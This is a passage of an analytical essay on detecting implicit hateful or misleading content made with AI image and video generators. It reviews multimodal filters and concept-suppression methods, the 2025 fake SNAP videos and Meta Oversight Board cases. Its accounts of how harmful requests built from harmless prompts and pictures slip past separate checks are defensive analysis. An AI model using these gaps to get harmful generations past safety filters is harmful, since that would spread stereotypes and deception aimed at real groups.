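|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 68.6% | 68.6% | 50.0% | 62.4% |
| Separate text and picture checks | 99.2% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.9% | 94.8% | 83.7% | 91.1% |
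| ConceptGuard | 99.4% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.6% |

When only the picture is harmful, a text-only check can do no better than guess. This check is also poor at judging text, because it only measures how similar a prompt is to the listed concepts. The separate checks, which include a text filter trained on the same data, match ConceptGuard whenever the prompt is harmful, so ConceptGuard's advantage is with harmful pictures.

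The separate checks work like the simplest filter in the first section. Even they could get a perfect score on this test if both were perfect, because every request that pairs a harmless prompt with a harmless image is safe. Ma, Cai and colleagues say that ConceptGuard can catch risks that arise "even when individual modalities appear benign", but their test contains no such case. Removing cross-attention lowered accuracy only from 97.6% to 97.0%, so the filter hardly needed to interpret the image and the prompt together.

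ConceptGuard was 96.0% accurate on 2,085 requests adapted from another benchmark, compared with 66.8% for the text-only check. These requests use the same three combinations.

The list of concepts includes "stereotype" and "dehumanization", which could in principle cover the colleague and the skunk. But Grok was instructed to use the concept's name in both the picture description and the prompt. Some test prompts use synonyms instead, but these are still far more explicit than an unstated insult. Many concepts, such as nudity and shootings, would be visible in the video. Others, such as tax evasion and overstaying a visa, would be hard for a viewer to recognise but are clear from the prompt.

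### Suppressing a concept during generation

ConceptGuard alters an unsafe request instead of refusing it. It takes the 15 highest-scoring concepts and removes whatever the risky words in the prompt have in common with them. Suppose, to simplify, that a word's vector is (3, 4) and the only risky concept points along the first axis. Removing the risky part leaves (0, 4). In general,

t_safe = t − Pt,

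where t is the word's vector and Pt is the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the 15 concepts. The filter edits a word only if the remainder is more than 2% shorter than the average remainder of the other words. It uses the edited words for roughly the first 13 steps of generation, which set the video's general content, and returns to the original words for the later steps. An image editor also changes the starting picture to remove the highest-scoring concept.

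Ma, Cai and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful prompts with CogVideoX, an open video generator. The share of harmful videos fell from 90% to 10%. For the 25 hate prompts, the number of harmful videos fell from 21 to 1. SAFREE, an older method that edits only the text, left 80% of the videos harmful, and editing only the picture left 62% harmful.

When the researchers suppressed concepts chosen at random from a single category, the share of harmful videos still fell to between 60% and 68%. Some of ConceptGuard's effect may therefore come from disturbing the request in general rather than from removing the harmful idea.

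A further reason for caution is that another AI model judged the videos. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested three newer AI judges on videos from four generators. All three agreed on only 62% of the videos, and they missed harm that came from picture and sound together. The researchers used human experts for their results instead.

ConceptGuard would have nothing to remove from the request about the colleague and the skunk, because neither word has much in common with a forbidden concept. Even if it recognised the insult, it could prevent it only by weakening "colleague" or "skunk", because it edits words one at a time.

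### Harmless pictures with harmless prompts

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to test requests in which the prompt and the starting image are each harmless. The researchers used GPT-4 to write captions for risky scenes and CLIP to find matching pictures in collections of photographs and videos, then removed unsuitable ones by hand. For violence, hate and illegal activities, they had too few pictures with more than one person, so they cut people out of separate photographs and put them on a shared background. GPT-4 then wrote a prompt for each picture, which the researchers edited. The benchmark contains 392 pairs in ten categories.

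In some of the pairs, the picture and the prompt are each harmless alone. In one, the picture shows two presidential candidates and the prompt asks for them to hug. In other pairs, the prompt is clearly harmful by itself. One prompt, paired with a picture of hands beside a knife, asks for the hands to "pick up the knife to stab themselves", which any competent text filter should block. Ma, Liu and colleagues illustrate nine categories and say that both halves are harmless in most of these examples, but they exclude the hate example, which shows people abusing staff.

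The tests covered three open models and two commercial ones, all several generations old. GPT-4o rated how unsafe each video was, and another model rated how well each video followed the prompt.

| Model | Unsafety, average | Unsafety, hate | Quality, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 19.7 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 21.5 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 13.2 | 59.8 |
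| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 9.4 | 46.9 |

These are average ratings, so CogVideoX's 44.5 does not mean that 44.5% of its videos were unsafe. The benchmark does not report that percentage. Runway's model looks safest partly because it often failed to do what the prompt asked. Its misinformation rating was only 1.0, but its quality rating in that category was 27.7.

The researchers also ran one filter on the prompts and another on the images. In seven of the ten categories, these filters failed about 80% of the time. The prompt filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts. This is good evidence that separate checks are inadequate, but the study didn't test a joint filter, so it doesn't show that one would do better.

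Most of the harm in SafeGen-Bench is visible in the finished video, such as blood, a fight or a man punching a giraffe. The hug contains nothing offensive, but it misleads by showing an event that never happened, which is an explicit claim a fact-checker could test. For hate, the researchers avoided prompts that depend on "subtle cues" such as eye contact, and asked for open acts such as removing someone's religious clothing. The low hate scores therefore don't measure implicit hate.

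Jiang and colleagues have a larger set of requests with only harmless inputs. Their benchmark contains 11,024 harmful requests that combine text, pictures, sound and video. In 1,450 of them, every input is harmless alone, and three experts checked this. The researchers also trained a filter, PerceptGuard, with a rule for these cases:

r_joint ≥ max(r_i) + 0.2,

where r_joint is the risk score of the whole request and r_i is the score of each input. If the drawing of the colleague and the request for a skunk each score 0.1, the two together should score at least 0.3. A companion rule covers harmless combinations, whose joint score should exceed the highest single score by at most 0.05. A request to cut from the same drawing to a coffee machine should therefore score no more than 0.15. These rules teach the filter that two harmless parts can make something harmful, which nothing in ConceptGuard's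 training did.

PerceptGuard caught 86.1% of all the harmful requests, while two general filters that accept every type of input caught 71.5% and 61.4%. It also beat both on the harmful requests in which each input was harmless on its own. However, PerceptGuard had the advantage of being trained on examples that the same team had labelled for this kind of risk. The harm in these requests is also less hidden than in Wang and colleagues' videos, where the audience supplies the meaning. Jiang and colleagues built their requests from harmful texts and kept the same target event, so in many cases the complete request probably still describes something viewers would see.

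*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses implied meaning in still images more directly. The researchers collected 51 pairs of ordinary things that can suggest something harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder. Fourteen of the pairs concern hate or discrimination. In one test, the model received a picture of one thing and a request to add the other. OpenAI's GPT-image-2 produced an image containing both in 41% of cases, and a classifier judged 73% of those images harmful. The generators did especially badly on hate and harassment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any single offensive object.

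Some of the labels are doubtful. One pair, a child and an arcade, is supposed to suggest underage gambling, but most pictures of children in arcades don't. A generator that avoided every such pair would do well on this test but would also refuse many harmless requests.

### Targeting relations between objects

Most suppression methods target something that people can name and see. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (2026), for example, tests suppression of nudity, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and the style of Van Gogh. An implied insult gives them no such target, so a method that acts on the relation between two things looks more promising.

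In *From Concepts to Interactions*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose a filter called DGSR. It takes only text, so it can't compare a prompt with an uploaded picture. Their example is a knife, which is harmless when a chef cuts vegetables and harmful in an attack. A method that suppresses knives altogether produces an image of the chef cutting vegetables with bare hands.

DGSR divides the prompt into people, objects and actions, which become the nodes of a graph. During generation, it tracks where each one is taking shape in the picture. The initial strength of the link between two nodes is

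w = e^(−d/0.1),

where d is the distance between their locations on a picture whose sides have length 1. Two things in the same place have a link of 1, while two things a tenth of the picture apart have a link of about 0.37. These links measure closeness, not danger. A small neural network combines them with the meanings of the words and the rest of the graph, and gives each relation a risk score from 0 to 1.

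DGSR then averages the highest tenth of the risk scores. If the average reaches a threshold, DGSR shrinks the vectors for the words involved and reduces those words' influence on the relevant parts of the image. For example, if the riskiest relation leading from "knife" scores 0.8, the vector for "knife" shrinks to a fifth of its size. DGSR recalculates the scores during image generation.

It learns the scores from pairs of matched prompts. In one pair, a man and a woman stand in a kitchen beside a loaf of bread, and the man uses a knife either to "stab the woman" or to "slice the bread". Training raises the scores for the relations in the stabbing prompt and lowers those for the relations in the slicing prompt.

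The main test used 180 new pairs of this kind, 60 each for nudity, violence and blood. Gong and colleagues looked at the cases in which the image generator FLUX.1-dev had drawn the harmful act and all the objects shared by the two prompts. DGSR removed the act and kept the objects in 70.4% of these cases, more than any of the three other methods tested. In the rest, the act was still there or a harmless object had disappeared.

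This is a much better test of selectivity than a list of forbidden words, but the two prompts still differ in an openly violent or sexual act, and the harm is fully visible. For video, the researchers used detectors to count the frames with nudity or gore. On one set of prompts for the generator Wan2.2, the share of frames with blood or gore fell from 66.4% to 26.0%. Counting frames may miss an insult that depends on two scenes, because each frame may be harmless on its own. Implied meaning is also hard to detect in single images. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that moderation models could not effectively flag images that promote hate or reinforce stereotypes.

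DGSR's design might still help detect implicit narratives. Its video version compares locations on the screen and ignores time when it sets the initial links. A colleague in one scene and a skunk in the same spot in the next would therefore start with a strong link, which the network could learn to treat as risky. But someone would have to provide training pairs for this kind of insult, and ordinary things can be combined into insults in endless ways. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors trained on some of their pairs did worse on pairs they had not seen. A relation-based method would probably have the same difficulty, and cases like the weather machine would also require background knowledge.

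### Damage to legitimate requests

Suppression can also spoil harmless requests. *CleanVideo* (2026) calls this over-erasure and gives the example that removing nudity should not affect people wearing clothes. *EraseAnything++* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that the earlier method T2VUnlearning often makes a video's main subject disappear or look badly degraded. The figures in Gong and colleagues look milder. On the generator Open-Sora, T2VUnlearning lowered the consistency of the main subject from 95.9 to 93.2 out of 100, while DGSR lowered it to 95.0. But this measure checks whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame, so it could miss a subject that is badly drawn throughout.

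Ma, Cai and colleagues say that ConceptGuard preserves what the user wanted, but they tested suppression only on harmful prompts, where a system that turned every video grey would have beaten ConceptGuard's 10%. Its detector seems to raise few false alarms on its own test. If half of the test requests are harmless, as the text-only check's 50% suggests, an accuracy of 99.4% means that it flagged little more than 1% of the harmless requests at most. The harmless requests are easy cases, though, because Grok was told to use "very positive, wholesome, and constructive expressions" in its rewrites.

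The list of concepts raises a more practical concern because it includes "fruit" and "beaver" for their offensive slang meanings. CLIP receives each concept as a bare word, so its vector for "fruit" probably reflects the food more than the insult to gay men. ConceptGuard's training may correct for this, but the suppression step uses the concepts' own vectors. Requests for a cookery video or a nature film would be a good test of whether the system interferes with harmless uses of these words.

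DGSR has better evidence. On harmless prompts, its threshold never triggered suppression with FLUX.1-dev or Open-Sora, but it did so 12.6% of the time with Wan2.2. Gong and colleagues also compared harmless images made with and without DGSR. Their structural similarity averaged 0.752, where identical images score 1. This seems to conflict with the zero for FLUX.1-dev, because the images should have been identical if suppression had never started. The second test presumably used different prompts or settings, perhaps with prompts closer to the forbidden subjects. The other methods did worse, scoring between 0.493 and 0.715.

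Checking a request before altering it seems to limit the damage to harmless requests. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system for image generators that grades each prompt and suppresses concepts only in risky ones. It disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional outer filter, with equal or better safety, but it covers only pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. PerceptGuard, which flags requests without altering them, wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless ones. The two general filters wrongly flagged 24.00% and 10.18%, so PerceptGuard did not achieve its higher detection rate by flagging requests indiscriminately.

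Suppression is less suitable for implied meaning than for nudity or gore. Someone who asks for a video of a colleague and then a skunk may want to insult the colleague, or may be making a film about a colleague who rescues skunks. If a filter suppresses the skunk without notice, the second user gets a worse film and may never find out why. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) warns that these techniques could suppress harmless or socially important content without people knowing, and recommends that companies disclose which concepts they restrict. That is easy for nudity, but a company can't list every combination of ordinary things that might insult someone.

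## The fake food-stamp videos of autumn 2025

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, helps about 42 million Americans buy food. Recipients pay with an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, when payments were about to stop, people used video generators to make clips of Black women boasting about cheating the program or shouting at shop staff over declined cards. The women talked almost entirely about themselves, but many commenters drew conclusions about food stamps in general.

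### From TikTok to Fox News

The best-known clip, which appeared on TikTok on 28 October, lasts 15 seconds and shows a reporter with a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviewing a woman on the street. According to the transcript in Duke's *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP Food* (2025), the woman says she gets over $2,500 a month in stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. She adds, "Folks say we're taking advantage, but that's how we get by." The day after the clip appeared, ABC News' *Government shutdown triggers food crisis for 40+ million Americans on SNAP benefits* (2025) reported that recipients were two days from losing their benefits.

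The account what.if1411 posted the clip with "#AI" in the caption, and the post also had an "AI-generated" label. Copies on other platforms had no such notice. AfroTech reports nearly 500,000 views for a TikTok post that has since disappeared, and over 1.7 million views in total.

Some of the clips predated the shutdown. According to Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women*, one from July shows a woman in a government office yelling that she can't buy her children Happy Meals. Its caption mentions Google's Veo 3 and links to a way to make a similar video, so it was partly an advertisement. KFF, a health policy organisation that monitors social media, reports in *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* that several clips gained millions of views within days.

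On 31 October, Fox News Digital published an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reported that the article quoted several TikTok videos as genuine, including one of a woman with "seven different baby daddies". Over the weekend, Fox changed the headline to "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral". An editor's note said the article had reported on videos without noting that they appeared to be AI-generated.

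Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* objects that Fox kept the same web address and timestamp, and that the note understates the error. The second complaint is fair, because the original story depended on real people making the threats. Fox later removed the article, a spokesperson confirmed to the New York Times, whose report appears in The Star as *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025).

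The rewritten article also contained a new mistake. In one clip, a woman says that taxpayers are responsible for taking care of her kids. Wilkins notes in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People* that the rewritten article described this clip as apparently AI-generated. But HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* reports that the woman was real and had been joking, and that an edit had removed the context.

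### What the women said, and what viewers inferred

The Atlanta clip contains explicit claims that this woman exists, that she receives over $2,500 a month, and that she sells most of it. The amount alone is suspicious. Miller (2025), in *Video Does NOT Show Mother Of Six*, gives the maximum benefit for a family of seven as $1,571 a month. At the same rate per person, she would need a household of about 12.

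None of these claims is about other recipients. She comes closest to generalising when she says "we", which could mean her family, her neighbours or everyone on food stamps. Other clips contain even fewer claims that can be checked. In one that Wilkins quotes, a woman in a shop says, "They cut my food stamps", and adds that she has babies at home who need to eat. Almost the same lines could appear in a sympathetic film about poverty.

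The generalisation comes partly from repetition and partly from who appears in the clips. KFF describes clip after clip of women arguing with shop employees, stealing groceries, or boasting about living on benefits. The clips mostly show Black women, but in 2020 white people made up 44.6% of adult recipients and Black people 27%, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by HuffPost.

Viewers who know the "welfare queen" stereotype can take the woman in Atlanta as another example of it. The stereotype is of a woman, usually Black, who lives in luxury by cheating the benefits system. HuffPost traces it to Linda Taylor, a Chicago woman of ambiguous race who defrauded the government in the 1970s and whose case Ronald Reagan used in his campaign speeches. Tom Mould, a folklore scholar who has interviewed SNAP recipients, told HuffPost that many clips take place in grocery stores because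 that is where Americans see strangers use EBT cards and suspect fraud.

Fox's original headline turned the implicit narrative into an explicit claim that "SNAP beneficiaries" were threatening to ransack stores. A fact-checker could test that claim, and it lost its support once the videos proved to be fake. Some commenters also stated the generalisation explicitly. Under a clip of a woman who claims to sell her benefits, one wrote that this was why the government was taking SNAP away.

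### What labels, fact-checks and statistics can correct

An AI label or watermark shows viewers that the events in a clip never happened. OpenAI's Sora, which produced the Atlanta clip, added a visible watermark to its videos and invisible data that platforms could read. But several companies sell watermark removal, and editing or sharing a video can delete the invisible data. The New York Times found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube without the automatic label they should have had.

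Labelling only some of the clips may make the others more convincing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research in which warnings on some items made the unmarked ones seem more credible. An unlabelled copy of the Atlanta clip might likewise seem more credible because the original has a label.

Even a label that everyone notices doesn't refute the generalisation a video implies. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* describes a user who identified a video as fake but still urged people to share it because it supported the user's views on SNAP fraud. The user didn't need the woman in the video to be real, as long as people like her existed.

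A fact-check has much the same limit. Duke searched the Fox 5 website and found neither the reporter nor the interview, and a veteran of the station did not recognise the reporter. These findings and the account's own label are strong evidence that the interview never took place, but they have no bearing on how many real recipients sell their stamps.

Official statistics make it very unlikely that the women in the clips are typical of SNAP recipients, though they don't measure this precisely. HuffPost cites a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, which found that for every 10,000 households on SNAP, about 14 included a recipient whom investigators found had committed fraud. KFF reports that more than 98% of recipients were eligible. The fraud figure leaves out anyone who was never caught, and the eligibility figure would include an eligible person who sold her stamps.

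To rebut a clip with these figures, a fact-checker must first write down the generalisation the clip implies, as in claim expansion. The clip's creator can then deny having meant it.

Real footage could leave the same false impression. At a rate of 14 in 10,000, a million households would include 1,400 with proven fraud, enough for a new clip every day for almost four years. Each clip would be true and need no AI label, but someone who watched them all might think most recipients cheat. Techdirt calls this "nut picking", which means presenting an outrageous individual as typical of a group.

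### Evidence of effects on viewers

The New York Times analysed comments on the Atlanta clip from more than 3,000 users, using AI tools to help sort them. Nearly two-thirds of these users responded as if the clip were real, and hundreds vilified the woman as a criminal, some in openly racist terms. Commenters may differ from the much larger number of people who watched without commenting, because anyone who believed the clip had more reason to write an angry reply. The newspaper also couldn't tell whether some of the comments came from fake accounts.

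The evidence that the clips changed anyone's opinion of SNAP is only anecdotal. Axios reports that they "seemingly" turned users against the program, but it bases this on comments. The person who wrote "Free ride is over" under another clip may have disliked food stamps for years before seeing it. No published experiment appears to have tested the clips themselves.

Experiments with other fake videos suggest that warnings reduce the videos' influence, but much of it remains. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty because of the video. When a warning identified the video as fake, 47.1% still did. The corresponding figures for a fake video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat were 87.5%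 and 56.0%.

Some participants presumably didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In an earlier experiment with the bribery video, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to judge the man guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. The official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of his story and not as evidence they had to assess.

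*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 1,250 participants. In the study's fake video, a witness accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made people less likely to consider the politician guilty, but they still blamed him more than people who had not seen the video did.

These experiments concern the guilt of one person, whereas the food-stamp clips invite a judgement about millions. An older experiment, described in Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, is closer to that second case. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a story about a woman on welfare and told some that she was typical and others that she was not. Both groups generalised from her. A label identifying a woman as invented gives viewers a stronger reason not to generalise, but this experiment can't show whether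 they would heed it.

Labels may also have little effect on political opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) recruited 3,861 people to test an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy. The label made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy. An article about a policy is very different from a video of a woman boasting about fraud, so this is only weak evidence about the clips.

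Statistics may not fully cancel the effect of a vivid case either. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* found that people's treatment choices were influenced by single stories even when they also had the relevant numbers.

### Jokes and dramas

A filter that checks one clip at a time could justifiably flag some of these videos. In the July clip, the woman says she will eat at McDonald's while her children stay at home with watermelon, a familiar racist trope about Black people. The scene with the woman in the shop is harder to judge, because a campaign against the cuts or a comedian who receives food stamps could use it too. A filter that blocked every request for a Black woman with a declined EBT card would also block their requests.

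Some creators say they are joking. The Root's *Racist AI Videos of Black Women Complaining About Their EBT Cards* describes a white TikTok user, appearing as herself, who complained that Michigan had cut her food stamps from almost $4,000 a month to $88 because she drove a new BMW. She later said "95% of my content is satire". *SATIRE Skit Shows Michigan Woman Complaining She Is Forced To Sell BMW* (Malashenko, 2025) checked a very similar skit in March, months before Sora 2 was released. The account that posted it had a satire label, but viewers still accused its author of fraud.

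The defence has some merit, because a joke isn't a lie and the label on the Atlanta clip suggests that its creator wasn't trying to hide how it was made. But a joke can repeat a stereotype as effectively as a serious statement, and viewers may never learn that it was a joke. Someone edited out the sign that the real woman in Fox's article was kidding, much as others remove watermarks. Creators may also be motivated by money. Axios points out that TikTok and other platforms pay them based on the interactions their posts attract.

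### Judging many clips together

Jeremy Carrasco, who specialises in identifying AI videos, traced a set of clips to one TikTok account. According to The Root, the account had taken a three-month break after a run of unsuccessful posts, then began showing Black women trying to use EBT cards where they aren't accepted. The settings include a coffee shop, a police stop and an air force base. Any one clip could pass for an absurd sketch, but viewed together they clearly cast Black women in the same role each time.

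A filter could measure that choice. Suppose an account posts ten clips, each about a different recipient, and picks the characters at random from all adult recipients. With the 2020 figure of 27%, the chance that any one character is Black is about one in four, which is unremarkable. The chance that all ten are is

0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002,

or about two in a million. The account has almost certainly not picked its characters at random.

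That alone doesn't make the series hostile, since a charity's films about hunger among Black mothers would give the same result. The filter would also have to assess how the clips portray the women. It would need software that guesses people's race from their appearance, reliable information about the real population, and a rule for how many clips are enough.

An account-level check would also miss a series that many people make independently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues defined distributed harm for the parts of one video, but here the parts are separate posts by different users. Each user could point out that their own post was harmless. The posts may form a series only in the feed of a viewer to whom the platform keeps recommending them. To detect the series, the platform would have to examine what it shows each person. It would then have to decide whether to remove the posts or just recommend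 fewer of them.

A later case shows that reviewing whole accounts is feasible when the complaint is that the videos are fake. In 2026, PolitiFact identified at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated videos of American service members, with 24.9 million views in total. The accounts became unavailable after PolitiFact asked the companies about them. TikTok cited its ban on AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, which it could apply without deciding what the videos implied about soldiers as a group.

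### How the companies responded

HuffPost asked OpenAI whether the food-stamp clips broke its rules for Sora and got no reply. OpenAI told Axios that its videos have moving watermarks and that it acts when it detects misuse or receives reports. Google referred Axios to its policy, which bans hatred and misinformation. Axios does not report whether Google thought the clips violated that policy.

The platforms mostly talked about disclosure. Meta told the New York Times that it could not always label every AI-generated video and was improving its systems. TikTok and X did not respond, though TikTok had just announced stricter disclosure rules and a setting that lets users control how much AI content they see. YouTube said that viewers wanted more transparency.

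OpenAI acted more decisively when a real person's family objected. In October 2025, it blocked Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about "disrespectful depictions", some of which showed him stealing from a grocery store, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. The women in the food-stamp videos are invented, so they have no estate to complain for them. Carrasco appealed directly to an account that posted clips of Black women with declined cards, and told its owner that the damage was "immeasurable". The owner didn't reply but deleted the video.

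## How Meta judges posts that name no one

A platform could label the food-stamp clips to show that the women in them did not exist, but it would still have to decide whether the clips attacked a group. Meta's decisions on such questions are unusually well documented in public. The company set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule it on individual posts and publish their reasons. The Board's *Knin cartoon* decision (2022) concerns a video that compares Serbs to rats without mentioning Serbs.

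### The rats of Knin

In December 2021, a Facebook page that called itself a Croatian news portal posted an edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper, about two minutes long. The edit moved the story from Hamelin to Knin, a real town in Croatia, and added a new narration in Croatian. In this version, the rats of Knin want a "pure rat country" and start persecuting the people they live among. A piper arrives from the village of Čavoglave and lures them, singing, into a tractor. The tractor disappears, and everyone else lives happily ever after.

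A reader has to know some Croatian history to see this as more than an odd fairy tale. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of 1991 to 1995, when many Croats had to leave the town. The Croatian army retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, and Serb civilians fled, some of them on tractors. People have since used tractors to taunt Serbs. Čavoglave is known for an anti-Serb war song whose singer comes from the village, and the song the rats sing honours a Serbian leader from the Second World War.

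The video had over 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta's human reviewers, all of whom spoke Croatian, assessed it about 40 times, mostly on appeal, and found each time that it broke no rule. None escalated it to Meta's specialist teams. Once reviewers had cleared the video often enough, software began to reject new reports automatically, to spare people from reviewing it again. One user whose report the software rejected appealed to the Board.

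When the Board took up the case in January 2022, Meta's policy staff decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech rules but not the letter, and removed it. While drafting an explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had also broken the letter of the rules and that every earlier review had been wrong. Meta didn't notify the people who had reported the video.

### The argument for hate by implication

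The Board's main argument has three premises:

1. Meta bans comparisons between an ethnic group and animals that a culture regards as inferior, in words or in pictures. Its internal guidance specifically mentions vermin.
2. The rats in the video represent the ethnic Serbs of Knin.
3. The ban also applies when a post identifies the group only by implication.

If all three are true, the video breaks the rules. Nobody disputed the ban itself. For the second premise, the Board relied on the name of the town, the piper's village, the song and the tractor. Any one of these could appear in an innocent cartoon, but it is hard to think of a reason to combine all four unless the rats represent Serbs. The Board also used viewers' comments as evidence. One commenter asked whether the page had considered the damage it was doing to Croats who live in Serbia, which makes little sense if the rats are not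 Serbs. A filter that checks a video before anyone has seen it has no comments to use as evidence.

Meta's first decisions depended on rejecting the third premise. The company assumed that its rules did not cover attacks on a group that a post identifies only implicitly. The Board replied that the rules did not require a post to name its target, though it conceded that they did not clearly cover implicit references either. The Board's reading seems better, because if a post had to name the group to break the rules, anyone could get around the ban by leaving out the name.

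The page could have argued that the rats represent the Serb forces of the war and not Serbs in general, since they start out as aggressors. The Board doesn't discuss this defence. What counts against it is that all the rats have to go, not just the violent ones, and that the tractor recalls the flight of civilians.

The Board also found that the video supported expelling Serbs, and that it contained a veiled threat because it referred to past violence. Meta rejected the threat finding, saying that a threat would need "a more overt connection" to the violent removal of Serbs. The Board answered that a metaphor can convey a threat as effectively as a direct statement. The threat finding is the weakest part of the decision, since celebrating a past expulsion is not quite the same as threatening a new one, and the Board did not expect imminent harm, but the finding of hate speech doesn't depend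 on it.

The decision records no dissent, although approval requires only a majority of the Board. The Board recommended that Meta tell users and reviewers that implicit references to a group count "when the reference would reasonably be understood".

### Why 40 reviews had the same result

Individual carelessness can hardly explain the reviews. If each had even a one-in-ten chance of finding a violation, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 would clear the video is

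0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5%. The reviewers more likely shared a reason. Meta tells them to apply the letter of the rules and not to assess intent, and the Board inferred that they thought they needed an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Many Croatian speakers would have recognised the tractor, so some reviewers may have understood the video perfectly well and still cleared it.

This matters for automated moderation because a post can stay up when the platform fails to detect it, when a reviewer or model misreads it, or when the rules allow it. Better detection would not have changed the outcome of the Knin case, since Meta had already received 397 reports about the video. A language model that knew everything about Operation Storm might also have cleared the video if it had been given the reviewers' instructions. Similarly, in the video benchmark discussed earlier, Gemini caught far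 more of the political videos once it had a policy that covered them.

Meta's initial decision on a Polish post looks more like a misreading. Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People* describes a photograph of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains "which hang themselves" and the caption "spring cleaning". Meta left it up at first. The post encourages transgender people to kill themselves, but to see this, a reviewer has to recognise the flag and connect it with the pun. The Oversight Board concluded that the rules were adequate and that Meta had repeatedly failed to enforce them.

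### Meta's narrower test

Meta agreed to implement only part of the Knin recommendation. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, Meta says it will remove implicit hate speech if someone escalates it and Meta can reasonably understand what the user intended. The Board had asked only whether people would understand the reference.

Meta defends the requirement about intent with two examples. One is a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally with the caption "wow". The other shows Adolf Hitler with German children beside Angela Merkel with Syrian refugees, and the caption compares Germany then and now. The people in the second picture are easy to recognize, but the post's author might be praising Merkel or attacking the refugees, so Meta leaves such posts up.

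The examples show a gap in the Board's test, because recognising the group in a post does not establish whether the post attacks it. In the Knin video, the comparison with rats shows that it does. But asking about intent gives more weight to plausible deniability, because an author can always claim to have meant something else.

The escalation requirement is harder to defend. No reviewer escalated the Knin video, so under Meta's revised approach it would have stayed up until the Board intervened. Meta does tell reviewers to escalate "trending" posts and any they are in doubt about, but a reviewer who is sure that the rules require an explicit comparison will not be in doubt about a post that lacks one. The Board also suspected that the software had contributed to the problem by automatically rejecting repeated reports, which may have hidden how many people were complaining.

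### A few people or a whole group

Even when an image clearly shows a particular group, people can disagree about how many of its members are being accused. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) covers two pictures, both probably AI-generated, that users shared on Facebook in the summer of 2024. A teenager had murdered three girls in the English town of Southport, and false rumours that he was a Muslim asylum seeker led to riots.

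One picture shows four bearded Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler in front of the Houses of Parliament while a plane flies towards Big Ben. The caption includes the words "Wake up". Meta's software cleared the picture, and no person reviewed it until the Board selected the case. Meta's experts then cleared it too. They took it to refer to the man or men wrongly accused of the Southport murders, and the rules at the time allowed accusations against particular people.

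The Board pointed out that almost nothing in the picture matches the Southport attack. It shows four attackers instead of one, a boy instead of three girls, and London instead of a town in the north-west. The plane recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001. These details are a much better fit for a story in which Muslims in general endanger Britain than for any rumour about one killer.

The other picture shows a giant white man in a Union Jack shirt chasing smaller Muslim men. The post gives the time and place of a protest, with the caption "Here we go again" and the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough". Meta found no threat and no target. None of the words calls for violence, but the Board thought that the picture, the caption and the protest location, posted after several days of riots, together plainly did.

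The Board suspected that Meta's staff were using a checklist made for text and looking for single elements that would each prove a violation. The filter that checks a caption and an image separately works the same way, except that here people were doing the checking. In its June 2025 reply, published in Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), the company acknowledged that its guidance lists no visual signs of criminality and said that a complete list might be difficult to write. Adding visual signs to the guidance would help with knives, but it would not help much with the giant man, who carries no weapon.

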